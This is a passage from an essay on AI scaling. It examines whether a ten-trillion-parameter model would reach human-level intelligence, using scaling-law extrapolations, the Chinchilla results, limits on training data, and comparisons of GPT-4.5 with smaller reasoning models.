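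Gwern's rough calculation implies that human-level prediction would require a far larger model. Gwern assumed that GPT-3's loss was twice a person's and extended the trend until the loss halved. That would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. Under Kaplan's rule for how model size should grow with compute, the model would have about 7,500 trillion parameters.

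Gwern called this extrapolation irresponsible, and it depends heavily on the assumed human loss, which nobody had measured on the same text. If a person's loss were only a quarter below GPT-3's, the same method would give about 400 times GPT-3's compute and 14 trillion parameters. Choosing a suitable figure for human performance could therefore bring the estimate close to ten trillion.

Gwern also misstates how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The essay says it halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so it fell by a quarter. The correction makes the case for scale look slightly better, since a smaller fall in loss brought the new abilities. Kaplan's formula predicts another fall of about a quarter between GPT-3 and a ten-trillion-parameter model, so if the trend had held, the next step might have been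 about as impressive as the last one. GPT-3 was a large advance on GPT-2, but nowhere near human-level general intelligence.

### Finnveden's extrapolation of test scores

Lukas Finnveden made a more careful forecast later in 2020, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. It used the scores of OpenAI's eight models in 11 task categories, including translation, arithmetic and common sense. To make the scores comparable across categories, Finnveden rescaled them so that random guessing counted as 0% and the best possible performance as 100%. For example, if a model answered 75% of two-choice questions correctly, its rescaled score would be 50%.

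Finnveden plotted these scores against loss rather than the number of parameters, because 300 billion tokens was a great deal of text for the smallest models and barely enough for GPT-3. A plot against size would make the small models look too good and understate the benefit of a larger model with enough text. Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the scores and extended them, then used a scaling law to estimate how many parameters and tokens a model would need to reach each level of loss. To account for the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found, Finnveden used their formula for limited text beyond about a trillion parameters, which gives a higher estimate of the compute needed.

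Performance improved at similar rates in most task categories, and GPT-3 was on the trend of the smaller models. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where performance did not improve at first and then rose rapidly. Finnveden thought this was because the tasks were narrow and became easy once a model had learned the trick.

Near-perfect scores appeared to need at least 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, at a cost of about $1 billion. In Finnveden's formula, compute grows as size to the power 1.74, so 1,000 times the compute means about 53 times the parameters, or roughly nine trillion. This is probably the best argument from 2020 for a number close to ten trillion, although Finnveden didn't single out that size. A thousandfold increase was also the optimistic end of the forecast. Finnveden put the chance of near-perfect scores above 50% only after compute had grown by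 a factor of 100,000 to a million, which implies about 130 trillion to 490 trillion parameters. That range includes the median size in Cotra's forecast.

Finnveden also did not equate near-perfect scores with AGI. A model with such scores could probably do much of the work of customer service staff and personal assistants, but would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks. Finnveden doubted that it could automate most of the economy. Scores on these benchmarks would give little evidence of whether a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

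The method has held up fairly well at predicting average benchmark scores. When Finnveden (2023) checked the forecast against newer models, GPT-4's average on the four comparable benchmarks was about what the curves predicted for its estimated training compute, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on WinoGrande. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined models of 36 sizes and found that overall performance followed scale in a fairly smooth S-curve. Both results support forecasting average test scores from compute, but neither establishes which score, if any, amounts to human-level intelligence.

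### What critics expected larger models to lack

Some critics accepted that loss would keep falling but denied that this would lead to AGI. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would more easily produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning. It also predicted that they would remain weak at such reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it".

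*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* gave a reason to expect this. It argued that neural networks interpolate, filling in the gaps between examples they have seen, and have trouble finding rules that hold beyond those examples. Its main illustration is the curve y = x². Suppose a network trains on values of x between −1 and 1. It can fit the curve there with many short, nearly straight pieces. If it extends the last piece, its answer for x = 10 will be about 19, while the correct answer is 100. Adding parameters makes the pieces shorter without giving the network the rule.

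The post applied this to science. Galileo noticed that a pendulum's period depends on its length but not on its weight, and the post expressed doubt that a larger GPT could find such a principle and apply it consistently. GPT-3 had answered only 35% of a set of conceptual physics questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In another experiment, researchers trained a small network on more than a million examples of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. The network still failed to learn to predict two steps ahead, even though its design could represent the rules exactly.

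The post acknowledged that small models sometimes learn an exact arithmetic rule after long training, which researchers call grokking. It predicted that this would be rare, because many functions can fit the same data and training has no particular tendency to find the true one.

The physics result no longer held by 2023, when GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on a college-level physics exam. Obvious mistakes that critics had collected, such as saying a horse has four eyes, largely disappeared too. AI systems have also proved mathematical theorems that no person had proved, which contradicts the broader claim that such models can't produce new knowledge. The example of y = x² was misleading because it concerns a network that has to output a number directly. A language model can write down a rule, or a program that follows the rule, and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

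But size alone didn't overcome these weaknesses. Between 2020 and 2026 developers also used more and better text and began to train reasoning models. The success of reasoning models shows that the limits people saw in GPT-3 were not permanent limits of neural networks. *larger language models may disappoint you* could still be right, though, because it was about bigger models of GPT-3's kind.

Other weaknesses have lasted longer. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* listed false but plausible answers among the problems that seemed solvable soon. Models now make such errors less often, but they still make them, sometimes confidently. GPT-3 also did not retain what it learned from the examples in a prompt once the prompt was gone. Today's models can take much longer prompts and consult saved notes, but their parameters still normally stay fixed. The post thus underestimated how well models would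 handle new problems and was too optimistic about their reliability.

### The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters

In August 2021 the chipmaker Cerebras announced that a cluster of 192 of its computers could support models with up to 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told VentureBeat (2021) that this would make "brain-scale" networks possible. In another interview around that time, Feldman, citing conversations with OpenAI, said GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and wouldn't be ready for several years.

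In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, the writer admits to having helped spread the number. In the retelling, Feldman's "several years" became "a few years", which made the model sound closer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure in an online question-and-answer session soon afterwards, but the writer did not publish a correction until April 2022.

The rumour continued after the correction, and by January 2023 people were sharing an image with a small circle for GPT-3 beside an enormous one for GPT-4. Altman called the claim of 100 trillion parameters "complete bullshit", as Futurism reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the image, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.

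The figure came from an executive who was selling machines for training very large models, and nobody at OpenAI had confirmed it. It probably seemed believable because it matched a common estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without stating its size, and most unofficial estimates since then have been between one and two trillion parameters.

A month after the release, Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that developers would "make them better in other ways". Fortune (2023) suggested cost as a likely reason, since GPT-4's training had reportedly cost $100 million. Altman said the aim should be to increase capability quickly, and that using fewer parameters, or several smaller models together, would be fine if that achieved it.

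## Early models above ten trillion parameters, and the Chinchilla result

In October 2021, while people were still repeating that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba announced that they had trained a ten-trillion-parameter model, M6-10T. The model is a direct test of the literal claim that any language model of this size would have human-level general intelligence, and nobody, including the people who built it, suggested that it did.

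### Ten trillion parameters in ten days

M6-10T is a mixture-of-experts model that handles both images and text. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes 48 layers with 10,240 experts in each. Each expert has two matrices of 1,024 × 9,984 parameters, or about 20 million parameters in total. That makes 209 billion parameters per layer and slightly more than ten trillion in the whole model.

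The team had only 512 GPUs, of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017. At two bytes each, ten trillion parameters take up 20 terabytes, but the GPUs had 32 gigabytes of memory each, or about 16 terabytes in total. Training also needs memory for gradients, the values used to adjust each parameter. The team therefore had to keep much of the model in ordinary computer memory and move pieces of it to the GPUs and back, which is slow. Each training step took about 180 seconds, and the team completed only 1,300 steps in three days.

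To speed this up, the team made all 48 layers share one set of parameters during the first stage of training. The data still passed through 48 layers, but the machines had to store only about 209 billion parameters, and a step took 14 seconds. In the second stage, the team gave each layer its own copy of the shared parameters and trained each copy separately. The run took around ten days and 15,000 steps. If the quoted step times are typical, about 11,000 of those steps were in the first stage, so the model trained with ten trillion separate parameters for only about 4,000 steps.

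When the team made the copies, the parameter count rose 48-fold, from 209 billion to ten trillion, but the model's outputs stayed exactly the same, so its abilities were at first unchanged.

M6-10T also had very little training. In ten days at their theoretical top speed, 512 of these GPUs would perform about 5.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a fifth of the 3.1 × 10^23 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The real figure must be well below that, because the GPUs were waiting for data much of the time. The amount of text is harder to estimate. Each GPU processed eight samples per step, and if a sample had 512 tokens, as in the team's smaller experiments, the run covered about 31 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3.

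For M6-10T, Lin and colleagues measured only loss. The model reached a lower loss than an identical one trained for the same time without the sharing trick, and it learned more from each sample than Alibaba's earlier one-trillion-parameter model. They left open whether these gains would carry over to useful tasks. They did test a smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained by the same method. Even after longer training, it predicted Wikipedia text only about as well as their 350-million-parameter model and was slightly worse at summarising news.

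### BaGuaLu and 174 trillion parameters

BaGuaLu, a system that Zixuan Ma and colleagues from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other Chinese institutions described in 2022, went much further. They used the whole of the newest supercomputer in China's Sunway series, with more than 37 million processor cores. The system performed over 10^18 operations per second on a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters. They also showed that it could run training for a model with 174 trillion parameters, a figure they compared with the number of synapses in the brain.

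The 174-trillion-parameter run used more than one parameter per synapse, if the brain has 100 trillion synapses. Its main results concerned speed and how efficiently the software used the machine. The run showed that a model of this size would fit on the machine and that its training steps would work, but it didn't produce a finished model that anyone could test for intelligence.

M6-10T and BaGuaLu therefore refute the literal claim, but they are weak evidence against the more careful claim about a well-trained ten-trillion-parameter model, because neither had learned much. In March 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an influential estimate of how much training a model of this size needs.

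### A smaller model with more text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of training compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters to make use of all their text and the largest were trained on too little.

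As the compute budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of training text grew at about the same rate. With ten times as much compute, a developer should make the model roughly three times as large and train it on roughly three times as much text. Kaplan's group had advised using most of the extra compute to make the model larger.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so it measured the loss of shorter runs before the learning rate had fallen far enough. This made training on less text look less effective than it was and distorted the trend. Later researchers traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's group leaving some parameters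 out of its counts.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new results implied that a model a quarter of that size should do better with the same compute. To check, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
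| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| WinoGrande, what pronouns refer to | 70.1% | 74.9% |

Chinchilla also beat GPT-3, and it beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared, although that model had 530 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as Chinchilla.

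The comparison with Gopher was imperfect because the team also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the way the model splits text into tokens. Chinchilla was also more likely to have seen some of the test material, since it trained on more than four times as much text. And the team compared only two large models, with none of intermediate size. But Chinchilla improved so much, on so many tests, that these problems are unlikely to be the main explanation, and the finding has lasted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the original guidance holds up when researchers deliberately disturb the analysis in various ways.

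Although Chinchilla was trained on more text than Gopher, it scored lower on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on a BIG-bench task about mathematical induction. Human experts still scored far higher on MMLU overall, at 89.8%.

### The Chinchilla law and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results. For a dense model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, the predicted loss is

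L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the entropy of the text, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. The second is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Too much of Gopher's compute went to parameters. Its size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, while Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.16, so Chinchilla's total loss is lower.

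The form of this law has held up better than its constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's graphs, and the published formula did not fit them. Part of the mismatch came from rounding the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other cause was a mistake in the fitting program, which made it stop before it had found the best constants. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

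The published formula had also contradicted the rest of DeepMind's paper. It recommended about 70 tokens per parameter for a model with Chinchilla's compute, while the other two methods in the paper, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained a new fit that agrees with 20:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

### Ten trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens

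Suppose a developer trains a dense model with ten trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, more than 160 times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. In the original formula, N^0.34 is about 26,300, and dividing 406.4 by this gives a parameter term of 0.015. D^0.28 is about 6,850, which gives a data term of 0.060.

| Version of the law | Loss that always remains | Size term | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|
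| Original, as published | 1.69 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Original, without rounding | 1.693 | 0.016 | 0.051 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

In the original version, the shortage of text adds four times as much to the model's loss as the shortage of parameters does. The correction shrinks the gap considerably, but the shortage of text still adds more. The developer would need about 126 trillion tokens to make the two equal.

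With 50 trillion tokens, the corrected law predicts that going from one trillion parameters to ten trillion would lower the loss from 1.870 to 1.852, or by about 1%. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would get only another 0.015 lower. Kaplan's formula, which assumed plenty of text and had no minimum loss, predicted a fall of about 16% for the same tenfold increase.

M6-10T is an extreme case. If it really trained on about 31 billion tokens, its data term under the corrected law is 0.30, about twenty times its size term. The law is for dense models trained on DeepMind's text, so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests why ten trillion parameters achieved so little in 2021.

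The third decimal place deserves little trust. The largest model used to fit the law had 16 billion parameters, and ten trillion is more than 600 times that. The two estimates of the unavoidable loss differ by 0.12, which is more than the size and data terms combined in any row of the table. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in their results at high compute, which suggests that the best models may be even smaller than the law recommends.

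### The compute it would take

For a dense model, training compute is roughly

C = 6ND

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to predict the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a ten-trillion-parameter model needs 200 trillion tokens, so training it takes 6 × 10^13 × (2 × 10^14) = 1.2 × 10^28 operations. Hoffmann and colleagues projected very similar figures of 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^28 operations, about 22,500 times as many operations as DeepMind used to train Gopher.

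An Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a well-run training job. A hundred thousand of them would need nine and a half years to perform 1.2 × 10^28 operations. The same work would take almost 400 years at the speed of BaGuaLu's supercomputer.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) finds that this version of the rule gives a good estimate. If a ten-trillion-parameter model has 300 billion active parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens, C = 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25. The same hundred thousand GPUs could do that in about 26 days, whereas the dense model needs 133 times as much compute.

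The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is uncertain. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit, or 40 trillion to 400 trillion tokens for a ten-trillion-parameter model. The best ratio also depends on the training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that 10 to 12 tokens per parameter worked best on two newer collections of web text, and that this didn't change noticeably with more compute. At that ratio, a dense ten-trillion-parameter model would be trained on 100 trillion to 120 trillion tokens.

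Developers often have good reason to ignore Chinchilla's ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train a small model for much longer. For that company, the ratio is more an upper limit on model size than a target. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with eight billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

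### How much text a sparse model needs

For a mixture-of-experts model, it isn't obvious which parameters to count when setting the ratio of training tokens to parameters. The sparse model in the example has 167 tokens per active parameter but only five per total parameter. Recommendations in research from 2025 and 2026 differ depending on whether the goal is low loss or good reasoning.

Sparser models generally reach a lower loss. Abnar and colleagues found that, for a given compute budget, the best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters. Each token then takes less compute, so the model can train on more tokens. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) measured how the best ratio of tokens to active parameters changes with the number of experts. With 10^20 operations, their best dense model had 1.7 billion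 parameters and trained on 9.7 billion tokens, or about six tokens per parameter. With the same compute, their best model with 32 experts had 669 million active parameters and trained on 24.9 billion tokens, or 37 per active parameter.

That is a sixfold increase in the ratio, but the increase shrinks as compute grows, so it can't simply be applied to much larger models. By the same paper's figures, it is about fourfold at 10^21 operations and 2.4-fold at 10^22. Nobody knows what it would be at 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 9,000 times the larger of those two amounts.

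These results also overturned a 2022 conclusion by Aidan Clark and colleagues that the benefit of adding experts fades as models get larger. They had trained every model on the same number of tokens, rather than using the compute that sparse models save to train them on more text. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), later scaling laws predict that sparse models' advantage over dense ones grows with the compute budget, and developers have been increasing total parameters faster than active ones.

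The number of total parameters worth having depends partly on the chips and cables in the data centre. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law at Amazon to sparse models with up to 79 billion parameters. Under this law, the sparsest design they considered, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive for any one token, always had the lowest loss. (The ten-trillion-parameter example has 97% inactive.) But very sparse models use GPUs inefficiently, because the machines spend more time passing tokens between experts. When Sarkar and colleagues accounted for this in planning a five-day run on four machines, a less sparse design was the better choice.

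Adding experts can make a model worse at reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained a family of models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. When they added experts and kept the number of active parameters constant, training loss kept falling and scores on trivia questions kept rising, but scores on school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell. In a second set of models, scores on coding tests showed a similar reversal once the models had enough active parameters.

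Models reasoned best when trained on about 20 tokens per *total* parameter. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that memorizing facts mainly requires storage, so more parameters help, whereas reasoning requires plenty of training for each parameter, and each additional expert leaves less text for the others. They tried to improve the sparser models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and by having them answer each question 128 times and taking the most common answer. Both methods raised the scores, but the models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer.

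If this result holds for very large models, a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model needs about 200 trillion tokens to reason at its best, the same as a dense model. With 300 billion active parameters, training would take 3.6 × 10^26 operations, which is four times the earlier figure but far below the dense model's 1.2 × 10^28. On 50 trillion tokens, the developer might do better with about 2.5 trillion parameters than with 10 trillion.

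That is a big extrapolation from small models and fairly easy problems. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that with more text, the best design might be sparser even for reasoning. Still, two well-known open models ended up close to their ratio. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, had 671 billion total parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 22 per parameter. Kimi K2, from 2025, had about one trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 15 per parameter.

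### The supply of human text

There may not be 200 trillion tokens of worthwhile text to train on. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public text people have written amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A dense ten-trillion-parameter model trained by Chinchilla's rule would need about two-thirds of the central estimate, or twice the lowest.

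The 300 trillion figure already allows for removing poor text and reading good text several times, so a developer can't stretch it much further by repetition. The amount of usable text also depends on how strictly the developer filters. In 2024 the DataComp-LM project, a collaboration among universities and companies, collected 240 trillion tokens from a public archive of the web. After filtering and removing duplicates, its recommended training set had about four trillion. Companies have other sources, such as books, scanned documents and licensed archives. In 2025 Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, including some generated by other models.

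Repetition works surprisingly well up to a point. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models on limited amounts of text and found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. After that, each pass added less, and by around 40 passes more repetition was practically worthless. They fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would have the same effect:

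effective tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. With 50 trillion different tokens, a developer would need nearly five passes in total (R of about 3.7) to match the 216 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for ten trillion parameters. On this formula, the supply of text alone doesn't rule out a well-trained dense model of that size. But the largest model in the experiments had about nine billion parameters, and a model a thousand times larger might start memorising repeated text, instead of learning from it, after fewer passes. Muennighoff's group also found that when text is scarce, extra passes are a better use of compute than extra parameters.

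Developers can also have a model write new training text, but errors can accumulate. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each mainly on the output of the one before. The later models lost unusual facts and phrasing and eventually produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this deterioration largely disappears if developers keep the human text and add the generated text to it.

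The more successful methods start from human writing. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had a model reword passages of factual text. In a test, a model trained on ten different rewordings of the passages, once each, answered 29% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 24% for a model trained on the original passages ten times. Feiyang Kang and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on one-third reworded text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than training on web text alone, when the training runs were long enough. Reworded text by itself was no better than ordinary text.

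Rewording helps a model learn what people have already written, but it can't supply facts that nobody wrote down. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, and the developer can keep only the correct generated examples. A computer can't check a business plan or a historical judgement in a comparable way.

These calculations apply to only one way of learning. Fifty trillion tokens is nearly 4,000 times as much text as a person could read non-stop in a lifetime. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that, with help from sight, touch and other people. A training method that needed less text would change every calculation here, and would probably matter more than a tenfold increase in parameters.

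### Lower loss and human ability

The Chinchilla law predicts only how well a model guesses the next token, even with unlimited text and compute. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked volunteers to guess the next token in passages from the web, and the volunteers did worse than one of the smallest models in the GPT-3 family. By this measure, language models passed human level years ago, when they still failed at simple arithmetic. The law's minimum loss of 1.69 or 1.82 doesn't mark human level either, because it estimates how unpredictable the text itself is.

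Loss is also an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with reasoning. Suppose one token in 10,000 settles whether an argument is right, and a better model raises the probability it gives the correct token from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002. A model could reduce its loss by the same amount by getting slightly better at predicting commas. The corrected law predicts that loss will fall by 0.018 between one trillion and ten trillion parameters. That drop could therefore include a large improvement in reasoning, or almost none.

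This uncertainty helps the claim about ten trillion parameters as well as hurting it, because small improvements can matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so 90% of the time. A 1% fall in loss therefore doesn't imply that the larger model would be only 1% better.

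Two models with the same loss can still differ in what they can do. Abnar and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted text equally well. The models were about equal in general knowledge and common sense, but the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension, perhaps because they do less computation per token. Letting the models write out their reasoning first helped the sparse ones more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. In the mathematics experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, some models with a lower loss did worse on the problems. The main advantage of a ten-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model is that it can store a lot for each unit of compute, so its loss is likely to make its reasoning look better than it is.

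## GPT-4.5 and the smaller models that outperformed it

Alibaba's ten-trillion-parameter model had too little training to show what a well-trained, very large model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a better test. It was the largest model the company had released and had plenty of training, but it answered questions immediately instead of first working through them in writing. o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, was far better at mathematics.

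### How large GPT-4.5 was

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's parameter count, but its *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes the model as very large and attributes its improvement to more compute and data, along with changes to the architecture and training procedure. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, placed it at "that next order of magnitude" after GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*.

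Outsiders mostly estimate that GPT-4.5 has several trillion parameters in total, and a few estimates exceed ten trillion. Chen's remark leads to a similar figure. If GPT-4 had one to two trillion parameters and GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute, Chinchilla's rule would make GPT-4.5 about 3.2 times as large, or roughly three to six trillion parameters. But Chen seems to have been counting efficiency gains as well as extra compute, so the model could be smaller.

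OpenAI charged developers $150 per million tokens of GPT-4.5's output, compared with $10 for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and $4.40 for o3-mini. OpenAI hasn't published o3-mini's size either, and the low price is the main reason to think it is small. On 14 April, less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5's launch, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from its developer interface on 14 July. It recommended switching to GPT-4.1, which did about as well on many tasks for $8 per million tokens. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 mainly because it cost so much to run, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about the model's intelligence.

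### Knowledge and problem-solving

OpenAI published these scores for the three models. On the first five tests, it ran o3-mini at its highest setting for thinking time.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
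| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU, exam questions in many languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 answered about four times as many factual questions correctly as o3-mini, while o3-mini solved more than twice as many of the mathematics problems. Broadly, more parameters increased knowledge, and reinforcement learning with longer thinking improved problem-solving. The link between parameters and knowledge fits the storage experiments, in which the number of facts a model could hold depended on its total parameters.

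The pattern has exceptions. o3-mini did worse than both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o on freelance programming jobs. GPT-4.5 also solved four times as many mathematics problems as GPT-4o. Neither model worked through the problems before answering, so better pretraining probably improved problem-solving too. But GPT-4o was nine months older, and OpenAI had changed its methods since then, so size can't account for all of the improvement.

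Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *GPT-4.5* that it was hard to see what the new parameters had achieved, apart from large gains on factual tests. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's only 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. Still, Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists GPT-4.5 as the best non-reasoning model at its release.

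A very small model could be good at solving math problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a seven-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from R1, its much larger reasoning model. The small model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, well above GPT-4.5, but only 49% on GPQA.

### How a reasoning model learns

Training a reasoning model starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions. The model writes several attempts at each problem, with its working, and a program checks the final answers. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The whole process repeats for thousands of rounds.

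Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, 0.43. The two right attempts get +1.73 each and the six wrong ones get −0.58 each. These numbers determine how strongly the training program encourages or discourages each attempt.

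This method doesn't require anyone to write out the correct way to reason. If checking intermediate results leads to more right answers, training makes the model check them more often. When DeepSeek applied the method to a 671-billion-parameter base model, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no change in the number of parameters. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though DeepSeek had not rewarded length.

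### Why longer thinking can replace parameters

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. At two operations per parameter, a dense model with ten trillion parameters performs 2 × 10^13 operations per token. A dense model with 100 billion parameters performs that many operations when it writes 100 tokens.

Writing also lets a model do calculations in sequence. To answer 47 × 36 immediately, it has to work out the first digit of the result in one pass through its layers. If it writes out its working, it can calculate 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and add them to get 1,692. Each result becomes part of the text the model reads when it predicts the next token, so later steps can build on it. A problem with 50 such steps might need more layers than the model has, but writing lets the model reuse its layers. It can also find a mistake and try another approach.

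In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues compared giving a language model more time to answer mathematics problems with making the model larger. With the same total computation, a small model that used its extra time well could outperform a model 14 times as large on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra pretraining helped more.

Reasoning helps less with facts that a model has not stored, because a model cannot work out a minor politician's birthplace by reasoning alone. A search tool might find it, and OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* describes models that search the web several times while reasoning. GPT-4.5's main advantage, its stored knowledge, therefore matters less when a test allows tools.

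### Similar pretraining, different ability

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code kept out of training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded two weeks later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which points out that loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures behind this argument. Its scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. On Epoch AI's own version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

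| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but both reasoning models score higher. o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5's better pretraining added 10 points. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

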